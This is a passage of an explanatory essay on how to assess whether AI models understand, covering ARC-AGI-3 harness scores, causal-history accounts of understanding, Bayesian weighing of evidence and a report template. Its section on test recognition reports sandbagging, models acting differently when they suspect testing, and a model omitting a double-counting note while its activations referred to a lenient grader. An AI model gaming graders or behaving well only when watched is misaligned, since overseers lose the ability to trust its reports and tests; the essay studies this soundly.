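Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly for a real system, because no general method can find the shortest program for a task. The practical lesson is to choose tasks that the developers haven't seen and that people and machines approach with similar knowledge. Chollet suggests relying only on what psychologists call core knowledge, which people seem to have from very early in life. It includes the ideas that objects persist and that some of them pursue goals.

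The measure is also about learning, which is different from understanding. EQUATION starts with everything it needs, so its generalisation difficulty and its score are both zero, although Dr Decode thinks it understands falling objects. Similarly, a retired engineer may understand bridges very well but be slow to learn anything new. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence, but doubts that it accounts for our whole intuitive notion of intelligence. Chollet doesn't claim that his definition is the only correct one. An assessor can accept his point that a score means less when a system was heavily prepared for the test without accepting his definition of intelligence.

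### One model with two scores on ARC-AGI-3

Chollet co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, and its games follow his advice. Each game uses a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, and the player has a handful of actions and no instructions. People and models have to find out what the objects do and what counts as winning. The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols. They also rejected games that were too alike. As a rule of thumb, two games were too alike if one program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate solutions combined. The foundation's 110 private games are harder than the 25 public ones and deliberately different from them.

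In March 2026, the best of the leading models scored 0.5 per cent on the private games that ARC Prize uses to test commercial models. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with one harness and 99.9 per cent with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

These are not percentages of games won. On each level, the score is roughly

(number of actions in the human baseline / number of actions the model took)²,

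so a model that took ten times as many actions as the baseline would get 1 per cent. A model that finished every level but took 26 per cent more actions than the baseline would score 1 / 1.26² ≈ 63 per cent. So would a model that was as efficient as people but failed some of the later levels.

The two headline scores also come from different settings for how much the model reasons. With the same settings, the scores were as follows.

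| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's context management |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface, and the model has to write down anything it needs to remember. The other harness keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and summarises long conversations. OpenAI had complained in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), that the standard harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move and dropped its oldest moves once the record grew too long. When the company changed both settings, the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent on the public games.

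Astra scored 62.7 per cent by exploring the games, working out their rules and deciding what to write down. Its 99.9 per cent also depended on OpenAI's way of managing its memory. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* makes a similar distinction, and points out that many people compared the 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, which came from the standard harness. The fair comparison is between Sol's 7.8 per cent and Astra's 62.7 per cent.

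But the extra 37 points should not be counted as programmed skill, because OpenAI's harness stores what the model has worked out and, as far as the published descriptions go, contains no hints about the games, unlike the one that helped Claude to 97.1 per cent. A person would also score lower if she lost her memories after each move and had only her notes, and the people in the foundation's tests kept their memories. The standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies because it treats them alike, but for comparing Astra with people, OpenAI's seems closer to the conditions the people had.

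The gap is also evidence about where Astra's success came from. Replaying a memorised solution takes little memory beyond knowing which move comes next. If losing its earlier reasoning and observations hurts a model badly, it was probably using things it had found out during the game. This comparison is a messy version of the erasure check from the first table, because the harnesses differ in more than one way. Keeping private reasoning probably doesn't explain the whole gap. With reasoning effort set to none, there should have been little of it to keep, yet the score still rose by more than 60 points. A better record of the game itself may have helped as much.

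Astra's notes support the same conclusion. ARC Prize reports that Astra invented a compact shorthand for the state of each game and for sequences of planned moves. In a separate experiment, Astra could also write and run code. For a game with a maze, guards and patrols, it first wrote a program to find its way, later added programs for combat and for predicting the patrols, and used another to check its predictions against what happened. Astra wrote these programs during the test, so nobody can have supplied them in advance, although it presumably learned how to write maze-solving programs from its training data.

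None of this shows how much Astra had practised on similar games. The public games had been available for months, and a developer could have generated thousands more like them. With OpenAI's harness and maximum reasoning effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. Either a very efficient learner or a player with long experience of such games could do that. Chollet's measure would rate the experienced player much lower, because it divides by experience. The foundation can't tell which kind of player Astra is, because it can't see Astra's training data or the reasoning that OpenAI's harness preserves. It says it isn't claiming that Astra has human-level general intelligence, partly because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

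### Whether understanding needs the right history

A system's history is evidence about whether it understands, and some philosophers think that history is also part of what understanding is. Chen and colleagues describe this as a requirement that a system's internal structure or abilities have the right causal connection to the thing it understands.

The argument is most persuasive for reference, the relation that makes a word or thought about one thing rather than another. On causal accounts, we can talk about Napoleon because earlier speakers passed the name down to us in a chain that leads back to him. Chen and colleagues apply the idea to an image classifier that labels a picture "class 949". The number is arbitrary, and it means strawberries because the people who labelled the training images were looking at pictures of strawberries.

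Their other example is an AI therapist that has learned about a patient called Alex from many conversations. A second Alex, whom it has never met, is so similar that conversations with her would have left the system in exactly the same internal state. Intuitively, the therapist understands the first Alex but not the second. Its internals and abilities don't distinguish them, so any difference in understanding can only lie in its history.

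If this is right, it isn't clear whether language models meet the requirement. Some philosophers think they do, because the models learned from text by people who had seen strawberries or belonged to communities with a link to Napoleon. Others think a connection through text isn't enough without senses or an intention to communicate.

Infants are the usual counterexample to the stronger claim that a system must have learned what it understands. From very early on, they seem to expect objects to persist. If some of that knowledge is inborn, we wouldn't conclude that infants don't understand objects. By the same reasoning, an ability doesn't fall short of understanding merely because a programmer supplied it. But defenders of the historical requirement can accept this, because natural selection shaped infants' expectations in a world of persisting objects. Infants therefore have a suitable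 history, even if they didn't learn those expectations individually.

The philosopher Donald Davidson described a harder case for them in 1987. Lightning destroys Davidson's body in a swamp and, by coincidence, turns a nearby dead tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, goes home, greets Davidson's friends and seems to write philosophy papers. He has no history of learning or evolution. Davidson concluded that Swampman can't recognise the friends, since he never met them, and that he means nothing by his words. Many readers find this hard to accept. If Swampman can explain why Sally will look in the basket, and answer any further question about her as well as Davidson would have, it seems odd to deny that he understands the story because of how his body came about.

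We can accept part of both views. History seems to matter to which particular person or thing a thought is about, as with the two Alexes. It is less clear that history matters to understanding something general, such as addition or the fact that people act on false beliefs. A causal link to Sally can't be necessary, because she doesn't exist.

Swampman also shows that history stops being useful as evidence once we know a system's structure well enough to predict its behaviour. By stipulation, he has the same structure as Davidson, so we can predict what he will say without knowing where he came from. An assessor never knows a large model that well. If she learns that it was trained on thousands of false-belief stories, she has good reason to expect more failures on unfamiliar plots, even if she thinks history has nothing to do with what understanding is.

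People who treat a model's history as a requirement for understanding can also disagree with those who treat it only as evidence. Chen and colleagues note that training on artificial data can improve a model's performance while weakening its connection to the real world. The first group might then say that the model understands less, while the second would want to know whether the improvement extends to new cases. The two groups agree when developers repeatedly train models on the output of earlier models, because the connection to the original data disappears and performance collapses as well.

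How a system acquired an ability is a useful but fallible guide to how general that ability is. EQUATION's formula gives an answer for any length of fall, even though a person wrote it. The language models that Nikankin and colleagues studied learned arithmetic in training but still got some three-digit sums wrong.

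## Combining test results with internal evidence

Chen and colleagues give an example in which four scientists argue about whether an AI system understands anxiety. The first has decoded key features of anxiety from the system's middle layers. The second cites the system's excellent benchmark scores, the third has studied its training and its interactions with the world, and the fourth has a theory about what, if anything, it experiences. Chen and colleagues think that whose evidence should take precedence depends on the account of understanding one adopts.

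Whichever account of understanding an assessor chooses, she still wants to know whether the model relies on a general procedure or on stored answers, and she needs a way to weigh different kinds of evidence.

### Agreement and conflict

The evidence is strongest when a model passes a test with new items and researchers have also found a fitting mechanism and confirmed it by intervention. The large Llama model that used lookbacks in the restaurant stories comes close to this standard. Together, the two kinds of evidence support the claim that a model has a general procedure, but only for the kinds of story in which the model passed the test and the swaps worked. The mechanism also suggests what to test next. For instance, if a model labels characters by their order of appearance, a tester could try a story with ten characters, or one in which two people share a name.

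Often a model passes a test but researchers find no mechanism behind its answers. The model may be using a shortcut or stored answers, or it may be using a procedure that the researchers missed. On an ability-based account, the assessor can still claim that the model has the ability within the range she tested, but on a model-based account she should leave the question open. She needs more varied test items, and she needs to know whether her search could have found the procedure. She can check this by running the same search on a small network trained to use the procedure. If the search misses it there too, its failure on the larger model is very little evidence that the procedure is absent.

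A model can also fail a test even though the information it needs is present in its internals. Mistral-7B got most false-belief questions wrong, although probes could read the characters' beliefs from its activations. *Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?* (2025) describes a more general version of this, in which features taken from a model's activations and attention helped to separate its right answers from its wrong ones in mathematics, trivia and academic questions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that when the model invented facts, its activations sometimes represented them as fabrications. Anthropic read the activations with a natural language autoencoder (NLA), a tool that translates them into short English descriptions.

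When a model fails a test but a probe finds the relevant information in its internals, the evidence supports the claim that the model has the information and doesn't use it in its answer. It doesn't support the stronger claim that the model understands but doesn't show it. The next step is to change the question's format, add a reminder, or strengthen the representation and see whether the answers improve. If they do, the model had at least part of the ability and something was blocking it. If nothing helps, the probe may have detected something other than that information.

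If a model fails a test and researchers find no evidence of the ability in its internals, the model seems to lack the ability. Before concluding this, the assessor should check that people pass the same items and that the model can follow the story and answer in the required format. If both are true, she can report that this version of the model shows no sign of the ability and move on to other work.

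### A calculation with invented figures

How much should each result change her mind? We can work this out by asking how probable the result would be if the model had a general procedure, and how probable it would be if the model had only stored answers. Dividing the first probability by the second gives a likelihood ratio, and

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

All the figures below are invented.

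| Result | Probability with a general procedure | Probability with stored answers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes public items | 0.95 | 0.60 | 1.6 |
| Passes new items | 0.95 | 0.10 | 9.5 |
| Fails new items | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.056 |
| Researchers find the predicted mechanism | 0.70 | 0.05 | 14 |
| Researchers look and don't find it | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.32 |

Suppose the assessor starts with odds of 1 to 1 that the model has a general procedure. Passing the public items raises the odds to only 1.6 to 1, because contamination makes a pass likely either way. Passing the new items as well raises them to 1.6 × 9.5 ≈ 15 to 1, a probability of 94 per cent. If researchers then find the mechanism, the odds rise to about 211 to 1. The next table gives the final probability that a model has a general procedure, given that it has passed the public items.

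| | Mechanism found | Nobody looked | Looked and not found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes new items | 99.5% | 94% | 83% |
| Fails new items | 55% | 8% | 3% |

The middle column matters because most outside assessors can't look inside the leading models. If nobody has looked, the ratio is 1, and using 0.32 would be a mistake.

Finding the mechanism multiplies the odds by 14, but failing to find it divides them by only about 3, because researchers would miss a real mechanism three times in ten (the 0.30 in the last row of the first table). This is perhaps because they chose the wrong labels or because the model uses a method they don't recognise. With a miss rate of 0.30, the ratio for a failed search can't fall below 0.30, even if the search never gives a false alarm. With a better search that missed only one mechanism in twenty, a find would multiply the odds by 0.95 / 0.05 = 19 and a failure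 would divide them by 19. If a very flexible mapping "finds" the mechanism in half of the networks that lack it, the ratio for a find drops from 14 to 0.70 / 0.50 = 1.4.

The assessor shouldn't take the 55 per cent in the second table at face value, because a model that contains the mechanism but fails the test probably fits neither hypothesis. It may apply a procedure only sometimes, or have rules of thumb that cover part of the range. She should add these possibilities as hypotheses instead of dividing her belief between two that fit poorly.

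The starting odds also matter. A sceptic who began at odds of 1 to 99 would reach a probability of only 68 per cent after the system passed both sets of items and the search succeeded.

### When the ratios can be multiplied

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the results are independent given each hypothesis. If we assume that the model has only stored answers, learning that it passed one test must not change how likely it is to pass the next. The same must hold if we assume that it has a general procedure.

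Suppose the assessor writes a second set of new stories with the same plot as the first. If a model without a general procedure passed the first set, it probably has a shortcut that suits this plot, so it will probably pass the second set too. If its chance of passing is now 0.80, against 0.98 for a model with a general procedure, the second set contributes a ratio of only 0.98 / 0.80 ≈ 1.2. Multiplying by 9.5 again, for a combined ratio of 90, would overstate the evidence.

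Internal evidence comes from a different kind of measurement than the test, but it may not be independent of the test if researchers look for the mechanism using the same stories. A shortcut that works for one plot can produce both the right answers and a convincing probe result.

The people or programs making the judgements can introduce a dependence too. If two graders make the same mistakes, the second adds little evidence. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a post on LessWrong, objects that Anthropic's evaluators come largely from the same model family as the model they evaluate, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. In the assessment of Claude Mythos 5, for example, Mythos 5 was the investigator in the audits that Anthropic used to compare measures of test recognition.

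### Models that recognise a test

All these calculations assume that a model behaves in a test much as it does elsewhere, but it may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. It might apply theory of mind only when a story looks like a false-belief test, or it might deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Most of the research on this problem concerns safety tests, where a model might behave well only because it suspects it is being tested.

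Models have commented on tests for some time. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) notes that Claude 3 Opus spontaneously reasoned that it was being tested during an information-retrieval task. It also cites a 2025 finding that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could recognise tests of its values and often identify their exact purpose. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that open models' ability to detect tests increased with model size, following a power law.

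Counting how often a model mentions being tested is an unreliable way to measure whether it recognises tests. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models. Opus 5, released a month later, mentioned it less than the models Anthropic compared it with, and Anthropic doesn't know why. Before Opus 5's release, the UK's AI Security Institute tested it in scenarios designed to show whether it would sabotage safety research. Opus 5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 9.8 per cent of unprompted runs. But when the institute asked it to distinguish real records of use from synthetic copies, it was right 95 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for Opus 4.7. The two figures are compatible, because a model that can spot a test when asked may not think about it otherwise. The institute attributes the low rate of mentions mainly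 to its new methods for making scenarios realistic.

Internal evidence could show whether a model has recognised a test without mentioning it. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) built a probe from 16 pairs of prompts that differed in whether the model was talking to "a real user" or "an AI evaluator". They checked whether the probe could separate benchmark questions from real conversations in six open models. At each model's best layer, the probe's AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random benchmark question as more test-like than a random conversation, was above 0.7. Guessing would score 0.5. Yet at least 93.9 per cent of each model's responses to 1,000 benchmark prompts contained no sign of recognition, according to a language model that graded them.

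The probe also couldn't predict which prompts would lead a model to mention a test. The correlation never exceeded 0.19, and in four of the six models a random direction did at least as well. But adding the probe's direction to the activations made models mention tests more often. As with the Golden Gate Bridge feature, this is weaker evidence about the direction's role in ordinary responses. Benchmark questions and real conversations also differ in style and subject, so the probe may partly detect those differences.

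Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 compares three measures of whether the model recognises a test: probes, how often NLA descriptions mentioned a test, and the model's own estimate afterwards of how likely it was that it had been tested. Probe readings for scenarios based on real coding sessions were similar to those for genuine use, but the other two measures still indicated markedly more recognition in the scenarios. All three measures rose as scenarios became more suspicious, which suggests that they track something real, but they correlated only weakly with one another. Recognition may have several parts, or some of the measures may be poor. An assessor who used only the probes would have thought the scenarios more convincing than they probably were.

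A readout can also reveal a concern that is missing from the model's written reasoning. In an expense-auditing task that mentioned no grader, Opus 5 noticed that it would count one receipt twice and wrote that it would include both charges and note the overlap. At the same point, the NLA descriptions referred to a grader who might be lenient. The final report gave the double-counted total without a note. This is suggestive, but a description of the activations doesn't prove that the thought about a grader caused the omission. Anthropic also ran the search mostly on transcripts that its monitors had already flagged, so it doesn't show how common such cases are.

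Researchers can test whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour by suppressing its representation of being tested and running the test again. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* already included such experiments. With Mythos 5, Anthropic used three directions related to testing. Because any interference might change behaviour, it also used five control directions from pairs such as "The train arrived at the station" and "The train left the station". Suppressing the model's recognition of being tested modestly increased several kinds of bad behaviour.

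Anthropic had seen a similar effect in Claude Opus 4.6 and offered two explanations, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*. The model may behave somewhat worse in real use than in tests, or it may recognise misuse partly by asking itself whether a request is a test, in which case it would do the same with real requests. thezvi comments that finding out which shouldn't be so difficult. One obstacle is that this would require evidence from real situations as suspicious as the tests, and in the later report on Mythos 5 Anthropic says it has no reliable source of comparably high-stakes records.

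A model's recognition that it is being tested matters less if the claim is only about what the model can do. People know when they are sitting an exam, and we want them to try hard. Recognition matters more if the claim is about what the model will do in ordinary use. The assessor could put Sally's situation inside a routine request, such as drafting a message telling her where to find her marble, and compare the results with those from the usual story. With white-box access, the assessor can also suppress recognition, using control directions for comparison, and check whether the score changes. A higher score would suggest that the model had been holding back.

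### Brain scans and exam marks

We rarely let evidence about a person's brain outweigh her performance. If a student solves every new algebra problem we give her, we won't withdraw her mark because of an odd brain scan. Brain scans are much coarser than recordings of a model's activations, and scientists learned to interpret them largely by comparing them with behaviour.

Grzankowski illustrates another reason with a crow that bends a piece of straw to fish food out of a bottle. The crow could be following a fixed routine. We think otherwise partly because its behaviour is flexible, and partly because evolutionary biology and brain studies have shown important similarities between crows and people. The same goes for a child taking a false-belief test. Internal evidence therefore already supports our judgements about crows and children, even when nobody scans the individual, but we have no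 such background evidence for a language model.

Doctors sometimes let a brain scan overrule behaviour. In 2006, Adrian Owen and colleagues asked a woman diagnosed as being in a vegetative state to imagine playing tennis and then walking through her home. Her brain activity changed in the same way as that of healthy volunteers. A 2024 study led by Yelena Bodien found that 60 of 241 patients who showed no visible response to commands did respond in a brain scan or an electrical recording. Of the 112 patients in the study who visibly followed commands, only 43 responded in the same measurements. A positive result can therefore reveal an ability that behaviour hides, but a negative one doesn't prove that a patient who squeezes a hand on request can't understand the request.

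Some philosophers want to give internal evidence a larger role in assessing machines. In *The Turing Tests of today are mistaken*, Millière argues that there are hard limits to what behaviour can show about intelligence, so researchers should stop chasing high scores and uncover the mechanisms behind the behaviour. Grzankowski takes a similar view. Rapaport and others instead want one standard for people and machines.

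The calculation suggests that a single rule can give internal evidence different weights for a child and a model. Suppose we are 99 to 1 confident, before any scan, that a child who passes new false-belief stories isn't reciting answers. A failed search with a ratio of 0.32 would still leave us 97 per cent confident. For a model that starts at even odds, the same result would leave us only 24 per cent confident. The starting odds differ because stored answers and odd shortcuts are serious possibilities for a model but remote ones for a child. As researchers learn how a family of models works, the starting odds for the next member should become less uncertain, and behaviour alone may more often be enough.

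How confident an assessor needs to be depends on how the system will be used. Chen and colleagues suggest that performance may matter most when a system is a tool, and internal structure may matter most when scientists study it to learn about intelligence. They also imagine an AI psychiatrist that can prescribe medication. It would be reasonable to ask for strong evidence about both its performance and its internal structure before relying on it, because a hidden shortcut could harm a patient whose case no test had covered.

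### A template for reporting

The template below follows Chen and colleagues' five-step procedure and adds the evidence an assessor would collect along the way. The assessor also records the checks she couldn't do, so that readers don't assume those checks found nothing. The example is invented.

| Heading | What to report | Example |
|---|---|---|
| System | Exact version, settings, harness and tools | One language model with frozen weights, temperature zero, no web search or stored notes |
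| Target | What the system may or may not understand | What characters in short stories believe after missing an event |
| Account of understanding | Ability, internal structure or both, and any requirement about history or experience | Both, with no requirement about history or experience |
| Tests | Items, controls, wordings, human results and signs that the model recognised the test | 60 new stories with true-belief controls, in ten wordings; model 91% right, people 94%; similar score when the stories appeared inside routine requests |
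| Internal evidence | What researchers looked for, how, what they found and how the baselines did | Swapping the record of a character's belief changed the answer as predicted in 72 of 80 pairs, against 4 of 80 at an unrelated token |
| History | What is known about the code, training data and practice on similar tests | Harness contains no hints; stories written after training ended; training data private, so practice on similar stories can't be ruled out |
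| Scope | The narrowest claim that the evidence supports, and what remains untested | "In short stories about moved objects, this version usually predicts where characters will look by tracking what they saw." Long conversations and real people untested |
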